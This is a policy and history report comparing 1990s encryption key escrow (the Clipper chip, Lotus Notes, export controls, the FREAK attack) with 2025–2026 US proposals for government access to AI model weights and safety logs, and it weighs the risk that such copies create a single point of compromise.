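# Key escrow's single point of compromise and mandated government access to AI models and safety logs

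## Key escrow and government access to AI systems

In key escrow, a third party holds a copy of all or part of an encryption key and releases it to an authorised requester, usually a police or intelligence agency. In the 1990s the US government pressed makers of encryption products to build in escrow, beginning with the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls. Cryptographers objected that escrow would weaken the products and create stores of secrets that would be valuable targets for attackers.

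Since 2025, US legislators and officials have been asking for access to the most capable AI models, in some cases before the public can use them. This only partly resembles key escrow. An AI developer generally knows when officials are looking, which telephone users under escrow did not. The access also puts a model or company records at risk, rather than a conversation. Whether the old warnings about escrow still apply depends on details that are often unclear from the term "access".

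### Keys, escrow agents and the shared secret

Encryption scrambles data with a mathematical procedure, and the key is the secret number that lets its holder reverse the scrambling. The procedure can be public. In an ordinary system, only the people communicating hold the keys, and their software often makes a new "session key" for each call or message. A thief who steals one session key can read only that call or message and needs another key to read the next.

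Key escrow adds another key holder, the escrow agent. In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, & Trusted Third Party Encryption* (1998), eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Abelson and Anderson, describe two designs. In the first, the agent stores copies of users' private keys. In the second, the agent stores no user keys. Instead, the sender's software encrypts each session key with a key that belongs to the agent and attaches the result to the message. An official who has intercepted the message takes the attachment to the agent, who decrypts it and gives the official the session key. Both designs are forms of key recovery, the wider term for any built-in way for a third party to obtain keys or decrypted data.

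In the attachment design, every message a customer sends carries an attachment that the recovery agent's one key can open. Someone who steals that key and has been recording the traffic can read all of it without access to any user's machine. Abelson and colleagues compare the agent with a certification authority, a body that vouches for who owns which key. The direct damage when a certification authority loses its secret is that the thief can forge certificates, whereas a recovery agent's loss may expose the secrets of every user of that agent. Security engineers would call the agent's key a single point of compromise, meaning one secret, system or organisation whose breach exposes everything that depends on it.

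### What a thief could take from an AI developer

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies all of a model's weights and has the computers for it can run the model, though in practice they also need its configuration settings, runtime (the software that executes the model) and code libraries.

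A thief who has all this can avoid the developer's account bans and monitoring, and can train the model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The developer cannot take the copy back. The owner of a stolen encryption key can issue a new one to protect future data, but stolen weights keep working for as long as the thief has somewhere to run them. The US House of Representatives bill lists unauthorised access to weights as a "critical safety incident", alongside loss of control of a model.

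Model internals include the weights, the source code and the model's internal state while it runs. Stealing internals other than the weights can still be valuable. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside testers' access into black-box (put questions to the model and read the answers), grey-box (see some internal values) and white-box (see everything and retrain the model). Even with grey-box access, an analyst can use log-probabilities, the scores a model assigns to possible next words, to work out the model's size and parts of its design, which a competitor would like to know. Testers who can retrain the model and examine its safety classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers, learn where the safeguards fail, and that knowledge would help anyone attacking the public product.

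Safety logs are records of tests, incidents, monitoring and use that show how a model behaved and what its developer knew. Nobody can run a model from a log, so what a thief gains depends on the log. A report from staff who spent a month attacking their own model is in effect a list of attacks that worked, and it stays useful to an attacker until the developer fixes the flaws. A rival or a blackmailer could learn from an incident file what the company knew and when. Usage logs may contain users' conversations, and their theft is most like the theft of escrowed keys, because it harms people who had no part in arranging the access.

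### Three arrangements that share the word "access"

In the arrangement closest to escrow, a third party holds the key or a copy of the material. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate that September, would allow this for systems whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to give the Secretary of Energy, on request, the materials a federal testing programme needs, and the bill lists source code, training data and weights among them. A developer that refused could not deploy its system and would pay at least $1 million a day. If the Secretary asked every covered developer for weights, one department could hold a copy of each leading American model. The bill contains no rules on how the department should store them.

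Under other arrangements, the developer keeps its own records and produces them when the law requires it. Several US states have taken roughly this approach, though their laws rely more on scheduled reports than on demands. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the main ones. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 requires each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings. Under these laws, developers hand over documents but not the model. The agency still holds whatever the developers put in their reports, and it holds more with each filing, so the arrangement becomes a small version of the Hawley and Blumenthal one.

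Officials can also inspect a system that stays with the developer. The European Commission's power to inspect AI models under the EU's AI Act mostly works this way. Charnock and colleagues describe "structured access", in which evaluators work through an interface that lets them use some grey-box and white-box tools without receiving the weights. They add safeguards that other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically, records of every file an inspector opened, and on-site reading rooms. A break-in at the regulator's office would then expose notes and perhaps a login rather than the weights.

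Some of the most important texts of 2026 do not fit cleanly into any of these. The US Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July, would require developers to "make available" access to a frontier model, including its weights, to a centre at the National Security Agency (NSA) at least 21 days before release. Either supervised access or a copy of the model might satisfy that wording. There are hints that Warner intends a copy. A related clause has the developer attest that it "submitted" the model to an NSA test-bed. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, advises companies to prepare for secure transfer of sensitive model assets. The test-bed would also be open to operators of critical infrastructure, some of their software suppliers and other federal agencies, which would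 put many people near any copy. King & Spalding thought the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order signed on 2 June and already in force, directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order subjects that access to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, but the details of those requirements are not public. In mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that the administration had still not released the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether agencies receive copies of model weights or only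 test the models through an interface.

### Audit keys

An audit key would be a credential or decryption key, held by the developer or a third party, that would let a regulator read protected logs or access a model. No law or bill from 2025 or 2026 appears to require one.

Hawley and Blumenthal's US Senate bill calls for the materials themselves, and the access clause in Warner's US Senate bill calls for access to the model and the files needed to run it. Neither provision mentions a standing credential. The state laws that METR describes rely on reports and hired auditors. Perhaps the closest parallel to key escrow is the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill summarised in *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker. It would require companies to build in a way to shut their models down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security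 fine a company up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order. The company would still control the shutdown mechanism and carry out the order itself.

Key escrow for AI logs still deserves attention because a legislature could easily arrive at it. Suppose lawmakers wanted developers to keep detailed logs but did not trust them to leave the logs unread and unaltered until an investigation. An obvious remedy is to encrypt the logs as the system writes them and give the decryption key to someone else. That would be key escrow in the strict sense, and its danger would depend on how many logs each key could decrypt. If each developer had a different key each month, a stolen key would expose only one month of one company's records, while a master key for the whole industry would create a single point of compromise, like the 1990s recovery agent.

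### Two claims and a baseline

Comparisons between AI policy in 2026 and the "crypto wars", the 1990s fight over encryption, are mostly about export controls on models. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) cites the old export rules, which published the key lengths that triggered them, as a precedent for publishing the thresholds that trigger AI review. Export controls determine who may receive a product, whereas escrow determines who else can open it once someone has it. The US government linked the two in the 1990s by offering easier export terms to companies that promised key recovery, but evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

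In *Backdoors Don't Care Who Walks Through*, Galligan discusses the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic allow its Claude models to be used for all lawful purposes. Galligan compares a model stripped of its guardrails to a cipher with a backdoor, because once the special version exists, others can steal it or demand it. The Pentagon's demand concerned what the model would do, not whether officials could inspect it, but the worry about theft also applies to copies held by regulators.

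Critics of key escrow make two predictions that need separate tests. The first is that access requirements weaken products. Abelson and colleagues called key recovery systems "inherently less secure, more costly, and more difficult to use" than similar systems without the feature. The second is that access requirements concentrate risk in custodians by creating stores of decryption information that criminals will target.

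Both claims applied to key escrow because the same design altered the product and filled a central store of keys. With AI, one can apply without the other. A regulator that receives a model's weights on a drive has changed nothing about the model or the developer's systems, but has created a second place from which the weights can be stolen. An interface that shows a model's internal state to visiting inspectors creates no second store, but it adds a way into the developer's network, which can have flaws. Flaws in access features bear on the first claim, and break-ins at regulators and other custodians bear on the second. A concern like the second has already come up in AI policy. The June order also set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, called Gold Eagle, and Faegre Drinker reports commentators' concern that collecting so many disclosures on one platform could make the platform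 a target.

Both claims also need a baseline. Abelson and colleagues argued that key recovery opens a path to the data "where one did not otherwise exist". That was fair for telephone calls, because before escrow no single office could lose everybody's keys at once. An AI developer, however, already keeps its weights, code and logs together, and its staff use them every day. Lawmakers know this, and nearly all the state and international frameworks examined in *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, require security measures such as protecting weights against unauthorised access. Both claims should therefore be judged by how much risk a new access path adds to the risk that already exists.

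Some simple arithmetic helps, with invented numbers. Let p be the chance that thieves take a model's weights from the developer in a given year, and q the chance that they take them from a regulator's copy. If the two events are independent, the chance of losing the weights somewhere is

p + q − pq,

so the copy adds q(1 − p). With p at 10% and q at 5%, the total is 14.5%, and the copy accounts for 4.5 points of it. Had the developer been perfectly secure, the copy would have added 5. The baseline therefore excuses less than one might expect. A developer's weak security makes the regulator's copy look small by comparison, but takes little off the extra risk unless p is very high. Independence is a generous assumption in one respect, since a single flaw in software that both sides use could open both stores to the same thief, and then the second copy adds less. Inspection on the developer's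 premises has no q at all. It raises p instead, by however much the new interface weakens the building it sits in.

The risk calculation changes when a regulator collects models from several companies. Suppose five developers each have the same 10% chance of theft in a year, and again assume independence. The chance that all five are robbed that year is 1 in 100,000. If one government facility holds copies of all five models and has a 5% chance of a break-in that reaches everything, the chance of losing the whole set rises to about 1 in 20. No single developer's existing risk is a baseline for that event, so the AI regulator is a single point of compromise here, as the escrow agent was. The risk depends heavily on how the agency handles the copies, since an agency that tests one model at a time and deletes each copy before the next arrives never holds all five at once.

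## The Clipper chip, 1993 to 1996

The Clipper programme began with the TSD-3600, a telephone accessory that AT&T announced in 1992. It sat between a telephone's handset and its base and encrypted calls to anyone else who owned one, using the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the government had published. Matt Blaze, who worked for AT&T at the time and became one of Clipper's best-known critics, tells the story in *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device* (2008). US officials feared that criminals would use the box to escape wiretaps, so the NSA hurriedly designed a replacement for DES that let the police decrypt calls. AT&T agreed to use it, and the government agreed to buy the new devices. In a briefing for the National Security Council, the FBI's director, Sessions (1993), put the order at 9,000 devices for about $9 million. At $1,000 each, they cost half as much as the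 secure telephones that agencies already used.

### The government's case

The White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993), a directive, press statement and list of answers issued on 16 April, set out the administration's reasoning. Encryption protects trade secrets and private conversations, but it also hides crimes. The new chip would give the public stronger encryption than most products on sale, while still allowing court-ordered wiretaps. The police would gain no new legal powers. They would still need authorisation for each tap, and then key parts from two separate bodies, neither of which could decrypt anything alone.

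Officials saw two alternatives to key escrow and thought both were worse, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a review that Congress had ordered. They could do nothing and watch wiretaps stop working, or promote weak encryption and leave everyone's information poorly protected.

The claim about strength was fair, because DES used 56-bit keys and Skipjack, the NSA cipher inside the Clipper chip, used 80-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an attacker trying them all would face 2^24 (about 16.8 million) times as many. Most telephone calls in the early 1990s had no encryption, and an eavesdropper could listen with a pair of clips in an apartment building's basement. Supporters and critics often compared the Clipper telephone with different alternatives. The National Research Council pointed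 out that it was more private than an ordinary telephone but less private than the same telephone without escrow.

The administration accepted that careful criminals would buy something other than Clipper, and aimed to catch careless ones who used whatever was at hand. This required Clipper telephones to become common, but the government also promised that nobody would have to buy one. Officials hoped that a good escrowed product would shrink the market for products without escrow.

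### From an encrypted call to a wiretap

*Key Escrowing Today* (1994), by Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid, is the most detailed public description of the escrow programme. Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, was one of the programme's outside reviewers, and Smid managed it at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The paper lists the safeguards at length but does not assess how well they would work.

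Clipper combined the two basic escrow designs, since the agents stored keys and every call also carried an attachment for the police. After manufacture, technicians wrote three numbers into each chip: a serial number, an 80-bit key unique to that chip, and an 80-bit "family key" shared by every chip.

1. The callers press a button, and their two devices agree on a new session key for the call.
2. Each chip encrypts the session key with its own chip key, adds its serial number and a check value, and encrypts the whole bundle with the family key. The result is the Law Enforcement Access Field, which the device sends at the start of the call.
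3. The receiving chip checks the field, and the conversation begins, with the same session key encrypting both directions.
4. Police with a court order tap the line and pass the signal to a special computer, the decrypt processor. It holds the family key, so it can open the field and read the chip's serial number, but the session key inside is still encrypted.
5. The police send both escrow agents a certificate that gives the serial number, the legal authority for the tap and its duration. A government attorney confirms that the tap is lawful.
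6. Two officers from each agent carry their part of the chip key to the police on a floppy disk. They check that they are at the right machine, load the disks and type in the date when the authority expires.
7. The processor combines the parts into the chip key, uses it to decrypt the session key, and uses the session key to decrypt the conversation.

When the tap ended, the police had to erase the chip key and send both agents a confirmation. If none arrived, the agents would report the matter to the Justice Department.

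That erasure mattered because a chip kept the same key for life. Anyone who held the key could decrypt every recorded call the device had made, as well as all its future calls. An industry group raised this problem before the government adopted the design. NIST replied in its notice *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185* (1994) that the procedures for controlling chip keys lay outside the standard, and that designers could add technical limits to later chips. In the first version, only administrative procedures prevented police who had obtained a key for a 30-day tap from using it for years.

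The government kept Skipjack secret so that nobody could build compatible telephones without the escrow feature. The secrecy also kept most cryptographers from checking the cipher. A small group of outside experts, including Denning, examined it at the government's invitation and found no significant risk of a hidden weakness. The National Research Council noted that the group had limited time and resources.

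### Splitting a key in two

The obvious way to divide an 80-bit key, giving each agent 40 bits, is a poor one because a thief who stole one agent's half would have to guess only the other 40 bits. Computers of the time could search those roughly one trillion possibilities.

Clipper used exclusive-or (XOR), which compares two bits and gives 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. To split a four-bit toy key such as 1011, a computer picks four random bits, say 0110, as the first part. It then XORs the key with the first part to get the second.

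| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Key | 1 0 1 1 |
| First part (random) | 0 1 1 0 |
| Second part (key XOR first part) | 1 1 0 1 |

XORing the two parts gives back the key, 1011. A thief who steals only the first part, 0110, cannot rule out any of the 16 possible keys, because each one goes with exactly one possible second part. If the key were 0000, for example, the second part would be 0110, and if the key were 1111, it would be 1001. The second part alone is just as useless, because the random bits used to make it could have turned any key into 1101. With 80 bits, a thief who has one part still faces all 2^80 possibilities, roughly a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

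Splitting a key between two agents gives no protection if a thief gets both parts. If either agent loses its part, nobody can rebuild the key, so the agents kept backup copies. Threshold schemes also guard against loss by letting, for example, any three of five holders rebuild the key.

### The programming room and the safes

The White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) named two escrow agents, NIST and a computing division of the Treasury Department. The FBI's briefing had recommended agencies with no part in law enforcement. The National Research Council observed that the Treasury did not really fit that description, because it had its own investigators, who could conduct wiretaps. Both agents also answered to the president, so splitting each key between them gave little protection against a presidential order.

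Technicians programmed about 120 chips an hour in a room that met government security standards. Officers from both escrow agents had to be present. If one of them left, everyone left, and the room stayed double-locked until officers from both agents returned to open it. Each agent brought a disk of random numbers, and its officers typed in more arbitrary characters, so that neither agent controlled the resulting keys.

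NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), the federal rule that defined the system, required each part of a chip key to be "independently generated and stored by an escrow agent". The procedure that Denning and Smid describe did not fully meet this requirement. A single workstation generated each chip's full key and its first part, then computed the second part from the two. During each session, that machine held the complete keys for a whole batch of chips, so anyone who secretly copied its memory could have obtained them without stealing from either agent. At the end, the officers ran a program to erase the keys and locked the machine's hard disks in a safe. These were sensible precautions, but splitting the keys protected them much less during creation than in storage. After a member of the public complained about weak two-party control in the chip itself, NIST conceded that such control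 had not been part of the chip's original design and would depend on administrative rules.

The key parts were more secure in storage. The workstation encrypted them before they left it, using another key made from two numbers, one supplied by each agent. Anyone who stole the contents of NIST's safes would have had encrypted key parts and half of what was needed to decrypt them. Each agent kept four copies of its disks in numbered, tamper-evident packages, two at its main site and two at a backup site. Opening any safe required two people. The agents kept paper logs under the same two-person control, and the Justice Department was to audit every release.

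Attackers could also target the chips, since reading the data out of one would reveal the family key and the Skipjack algorithm. NIST cited an estimate that specialist laboratories would need one to four years and $1 million to $4 million to get through the casing.

The system described so far was an interim one that relied on floppy disks and couriers. The plan was to replace it with workstations that would store the key parts and send them to the police electronically within two hours of a valid request. The faster service would have suited investigators, but the change would also have exposed the key parts to network attacks, which could not reach disks in a safe.

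Sessions, one of the programme's sponsors, told the National Security Council that the list of chip keys gave access to every Clipper device, and that outsiders could listen in if the list leaked.

### Objections and sales

When NIST proposed the standard in July 1993, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals sent comments, nearly all opposing it. The number of individuals overstates independent opposition, because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, collected and forwarded 225 of the 298 messages. Of the 22 organisations, 19 complained that the government had not yet explained how escrow would work, 15 objected to the secret cipher, 10 worried about individual rights, and 8 said the standard would hurt American companies in foreign markets. Some commenters, mostly individuals, feared that a voluntary standard would lead to a ban on all other encryption. The White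 House had left that possibility open in 1993, but by February 1994 it was promising not to restrict encryption within the United States and was easing the export of Clipper products.

A further blow came in 1994, when Blaze found that users could defeat the access mechanism, keeping the encryption while shutting the police out.

AT&T was the only company that sold a Clipper product. The National Research Council reported that by early 1996 AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 encrypting telephone devices. That total covers four models, some of which had no Clipper chip and therefore no escrow. The Clipper-only model went mainly to US government customers. Private buyers who disliked escrow could choose a device from the same range with one of AT&T's own ciphers. AT&T's sales literature did not draw attention to the Clipper chip. Blaze recalls that most of the units the government bought sat unopened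 in storage for more than ten years.

NIST had estimated that the escrow system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. Even if all 15,000 devices had been escrowed, the running cost would have been more than $1,000 per device per year, about the price of a new device.

Foreign demand is harder to judge, because so few units were sold anywhere. The National Research Council thought it "highly unlikely" that foreign governments would buy a telephone that Washington had openly said it could tap. That seems right, but it was a forecast. For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed about a dozen people from government, industry and the privacy movement in 2021, and concluded that the fear of losing foreign markets was the main reason the wider escrow policy failed. Microsoft and its allies pressed that argument on Congress and the White House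 for years. Stewart Baker, who had been the NSA's chief lawyer, told Jarvis and Martin that nobody had examined the argument closely, and that companies might have satisfied a country like Turkey by keeping the keys for Turkish customers in Turkey. Another former NSA official thought the court cases over encryption rules mattered more. The interviewees were recalling events from a quarter of a century earlier, and had reputations to protect. Still, there is good evidence that companies believed they would lose customers because of escrow, and that politicians came to believe it as well.

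Clipper has no clear end date. Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher machines, calls it defunct by 1996, though AT&T was still selling the devices early that year. In July 1996 the administration announced a new version of the policy, in which trusted private companies would hold the keys, and began calling it "key recovery" instead of escrow. This did not win over foreign governments either, and the European Commission rejected the idea in October 1997, arguing that people who feared monitoring might stay offline. NIST withdrew the Clipper standard as obsolete in 2015.

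### No known theft

There appears to be no public record of anyone stealing key parts from NIST or the Treasury. This is weak evidence that the store was safe, because the agents had held keys for only about three years when the policy changed. Even if the chance of a theft were 20% a year, which would be alarmingly high, the chance of three years without one would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A skilled intelligence service might also have copied the disks without anyone noticing, or the government might have noticed and kept quiet.

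Thieves also had little reason to try to steal the keys, since the keys to a telephone still in its box would decrypt nothing. By the summer of 1994 the escrow agents had not released any operational key parts, so the release procedures had not been used in practice either. The stored keys might have become a more attractive target later, because the same two agents were also to hold keys for Fortezza, a computer security card that the NSA wanted to buy by the hundred thousand for the Defense Department. The National Research Council concluded in 1996 that only a body of operating experience could show whether the risks of escrow were serious, and Clipper ended without providing one.

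The Clipper programme showed that two agencies could run a split-key system on a small scale, and that few private customers wanted to use it. It also showed that an access mechanism designed by the NSA could have a flaw that an outsider found within about a year of its announcement. Clipper provides almost no evidence on whether a store of keys attracts thieves. Its clean record should not much reassure a regulator that collects AI model weights, which would be worth stealing as soon as they arrived.

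## Export licences and weakened encryption products, 1992 to 2000

The Clipper chip could succeed only if people chose to buy it. The US government had more power over companies that wanted to sell encryption abroad, because they needed its permission. Inside the United States, anyone could make, buy or use encryption of any strength, with or without key recovery. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, a history written for Congress in January 2001, describes export controls as an indirect way of influencing what Americans used at home. Most companies did not want to pay for two versions of a product, so restrictions on the foreign version often limited the domestic one too.

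After talking to senior officials, the National Research Council concluded that the two main purposes of the controls were to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence commercial products. The government could do the latter because a company that wanted a licence had to show officials what its product could do.

### The 40-bit limit

US law classed most encryption products as munitions, and the State Department had to approve their export. In 1992 the government agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, to treat some mass-market software more leniently. A product qualified if it used either of two named ciphers with a 40-bit key. Officials reviewed it once, and the company could then sell it abroad much like other software.

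The 1992 terms also limited key exchange, the step in which two computers agree on a session key. Common methods of key exchange rely on very large numbers, which the terms capped at 512 bits. These numbers gave far less protection than a 512-bit cipher key would, because an attacker has to try the keys of a good cipher one by one but can use mathematical shortcuts against the numbers in key exchange. The State Department set out the terms in a newsletter rather than a regulation, and could change them without asking for public comment.

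Banks and the foreign branches of American companies could usually get licences for stronger encryption, so the limit mainly affected other foreign customers. The National Research Council found that export controls had also reduced the supply of strong encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted it.

Forty bits were already too few. The Congressional Research Service reports that in January 1997 it took 3.5 hours to break a 40-bit key.

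### Lotus Notes and the government's 24 bits

Companies used Lotus Notes for email and shared documents. Lotus paid for two versions, a North American edition and an International edition with weaker encryption. In January 1996 the company announced a compromise for foreign customers. Kaufman (1996) posted its technical description to a mailing list of cryptography enthusiasts in *Re: Lotus Notes*. The scheme worked in four steps.

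1. Notes picked a random 64-bit key to encrypt a document or message.
2. The International edition took 24 of those bits and encrypted them with a public key that the US government had supplied. Anyone can encrypt with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt the result.
3. Notes attached the encrypted 24 bits to the data.
4. The recipient's copy of Notes recalculated the attachment and refused to decrypt the data if the attachment was missing or wrong.

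According to a description of Notes quoted by Cordian (1998), the NSA held the private key. With that key the agency could read 24 bits of any message key and had to guess only the other 40, which took at most 2^40 trials. Anyone else needed up to 2^64 trials (about 18 quintillion), which is 2^24, or about 16.8 million, times as many. Clipper's 80-bit cipher has more possible keys than DES by the same factor. If a 40-bit search took 3.5 hours, a 64-bit search on the same equipment would take about 6,700 years.

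Notes used a limited form of the attachment design for key recovery, because the NSA still had to search for each message key separately. Equipment that took 3.5 hours per key could find about 2,500 keys a year, enough to follow some targets but not to read everyone's mail.

Anyone who stole the private key would have gained the same advantage over every message from the International edition, including messages recorded years earlier. VTW, a campaign group quoted in *Lotus key breaking?* (Edwards, 1996), called the key a single point of failure for this reason. The thief would still have needed a 40-bit search for each message key, but those searches were getting easier every year. Lotus had built the public key into its software, so replacing it would have meant updating customers' copies around the world.

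An attacker might not have needed to steal the government's private key. Notes used RSA, a public-key method in which someone with enough computing power can work out the private key from the public one, so Edwards asked how long the government's key was. Kaufman wrote that the cryptographic software Lotus had licensed could not handle RSA keys longer than 760 bits, which presumably limited the government's key too.

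The table compares the work an attacker must do to break the encryption in three kinds of product. The last column gives the work for a thief who has the government's private key.

| Product | US government | Other attackers | Thief with the government's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 40-bit export product | 2^40 | 2^40 | No such key |
| Notes, International edition | 2^40 | 2^64 | 2^40 |
| Notes, North American edition | 2^64 | 2^64 | No such key |

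Even if someone had stolen the government's key, users of the International edition would have been about as well protected as users of an ordinary 40-bit product. Without such a theft, they were much better protected against everyone except the US government. But they were more exposed than users of the North American edition, both to the US government and to anyone who stole its key.

Kaufman's description warns of a possible flaw that could exist only because of the government attachment. RSA turns the same input into the same output every time, so Notes mixed random padding with the 24 bits before encrypting them. The recipient's copy of Notes needed the padding to check the attachment, so the padding was sent too, in encrypted form. An eavesdropper who learned the padding could have encrypted all 2^24 possible values with the public key and seen which one matched. That would have revealed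 the 24 bits without the private key, leaving only 40 bits to search. The whole attack would have taken 2^24 + 2^40 operations, hardly more than 2^40 alone. There is no sign that Notes had this flaw.

### The National Research Council's advice

The National Research Council published its review of encryption policy in May 1996, four months after the Lotus announcement. Thirteen of the 16 committee members held security clearances, and those thirteen concluded that the country could debate the policy properly without secret evidence.

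The National Research Council recommended relaxing export controls gradually without abolishing them. It wanted products with 56-bit DES to be easy to export, and it would have allowed exports of stronger products to approved companies abroad that agreed to hand over decrypted information on lawful request. The council opposed any ban on encryption inside the United States, partly because people could easily get around it and because it would probably conflict with free speech.

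The committee accepted that escrow could help the police and users who had lost their keys. But nobody had run escrow on a large scale or shown that it would solve the most serious problems the police faced. The committee also thought that pushing escrow hard could distort the market for new information services, and that nobody knew how customers would react. It advised the government to try escrow on its own communications first.

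The committee wrote that escrow gave users "a potentially lower degree of confidentiality", because its purpose was to give access to people the users had not chosen. Critics of escrow generally used stronger language than "potentially". The committee mainly objected to the lack of evidence.

### The bargain of December 1996

The administration followed the advice on 56-bit exports but attached a condition that went against the advice on escrow. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), an interim rule that took effect on 30 December, let companies export 56-bit products without key recovery until the end of 1998. In return, manufacturers had to commit to producing products with key recovery, and other companies had to commit to building such products into their own. Each company filed a plan with milestones and had to report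 progress every six months to keep its permission.

Products that already had key recovery got better terms, with no limit on key length. After a single review, companies with an approved recovery agent could export them to every country except Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria and Sudan. The Bureau of Export Administration could postpone naming the agent until the end of 1998, while companies built the system.

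Under the technical criteria, a product could not encrypt anything until officials could recover the key without the user's help or knowledge. Its output had to identify the recovery agent automatically. It also could not communicate with any recoverable product whose recovery feature someone had disabled. The agent had two hours to supply a key after a lawful government request, the same target that Clipper's planners had set for their electronic system.

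The rule included a safeguard against a single point of compromise. Agents had to arrange their work so that the failure of one person, procedure or mechanism would not expose the keys. The rule suggested split keys and control by several people, but required neither. Agents could keep the keys confidential by encrypting them or by taking "reasonable measures" to limit access, for which the rule's example was locks on the doors. Staff needed either a security clearance or both a clean criminal record and a good credit check. Clipper's escrow agents had followed much stricter procedures.

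If customers' keys leaked, the agent had to notify the bureau promptly, but the criteria for agents did not require it to tell those customers. Abelson and colleagues later objected that export specifications like these dealt with the easier problem of making keys recoverable but gave no techniques for preventing unauthorised disclosure.

Companies that made promises about key recovery were mainly rewarded with the right to export products with 56-bit keys, but this right soon lost much of its value. A 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to break as a 40-bit key, or about 26 years at the speed of the January 1997 search. But in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation showed that it could break 56-bit keys with equipment costing less than $250,000, which a well-funded criminal could afford.

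### What the policy cost

The best-known estimate came from the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, which calculated in 1998 that the US economy would lose $35 billion to $96 billion by 2002 if the policy stayed in force. *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B* (Gillogly, 1998) relays a newspaper report in which the study's main author, Erik Olbeter, called it the first systematic calculation by an organisation outside the high-tech industry.

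Olbeter's remark implies that the earlier figures came from the companies that wanted the rules changed. *Confronting a Crisis*, a 1996 article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, had given an estimate of up to $60 billion in lost sales by the end of the decade. The Business Software Alliance, a lobby group for software companies, published its own study of what key escrow would cost. Bill Gates was one of the chief executives who presented it, according to Microsoft's *HighTech CEOs Release Studies on ECommerce and Encryption at BSA Forum*. The alliance's members would have gained from looser rules, which does not make their figures wrong but is a reason to want someone else to check the method.

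The institute's range is wide, and most of it depends on assumptions about growth. The institute counted lost sales of encryption products, slower growth in industries that relied on encryption, savings that businesses would miss by using the internet less, and indirect effects on the rest of the economy. It estimated the cost of the administration's policy as a whole, without separating key recovery from limits on key length. Nobody could test the forecast, because the government abandoned the policy well before 2002.

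In 1997 the company Trusted Information Systems counted 656 encryption products from 29 foreign countries and 963 American ones. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University found more than 800 foreign products from 35 countries, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. Customers therefore had foreign alternatives, but these counts do not show how many switched, or whether they did so because of key recovery or short keys.

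### The retreat, 1998 to 2000

The government withdrew from the bargain in stages. On 22 September 1998 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) allowed banks and other financial institutions abroad to receive encryption of any key length without key recovery. On 31 December another US Department of Commerce rule did the same for several other groups, including insurance companies, health organisations and online merchants. That rule also ended the bargain after two years by abolishing the commitment plans and six-month reviews and dropping the requirements for recovery agents.

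In September 1999 the administration announced that companies could export encryption of any key length to most customers after a technical review. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* notes that countries the US listed as supporters of terrorism remained excluded. The detailed rules followed in January 2000. Congress had passed no law on the subject. Five House committees had approved versions of one bill to loosen the controls, and some of their provisions contradicted each other.

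Companies' interest in key recovery faded too. Living Internet's *Encryption Key Recovery Systems* reports that the Key Recovery Alliance, a group of about 30 companies, disbanded in 1999 because of pressure from civil rights groups. The timing suggests the simpler explanation that companies no longer needed to promise key recovery to get an export licence.

### FREAK and Logjam

The export rules left weak encryption in products for another 15 years. Browsers and websites protect their traffic with TLS, the protocol used for addresses that begin with "https". Early versions included weak modes, with key-exchange numbers of no more than 512 bits, so that products could meet the export terms. After the rules changed, many servers kept these modes to communicate with old software.

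In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. The attacker sits between a browser and a website and changes the browser's opening request to ask for export-grade encryption. A server that still supports it replies with a 512-bit RSA key. Many browsers had bugs that made them accept this key even though they had not asked for it. The attacker could then break the key and read or alter the traffic.

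Breaking a 512-bit RSA key took days of computing, too long to attack a single visit to a website. But web servers reused their keys because making new ones takes a lot of computation, as Matthew Green, a cryptographer who helped coordinate the disclosure, explained in *Attack of the week* (2015). An attacker could therefore break a server's key once and use it on many connections. The affected sites included the NSA's website, the White House's website and the page where people sent tips to the FBI.

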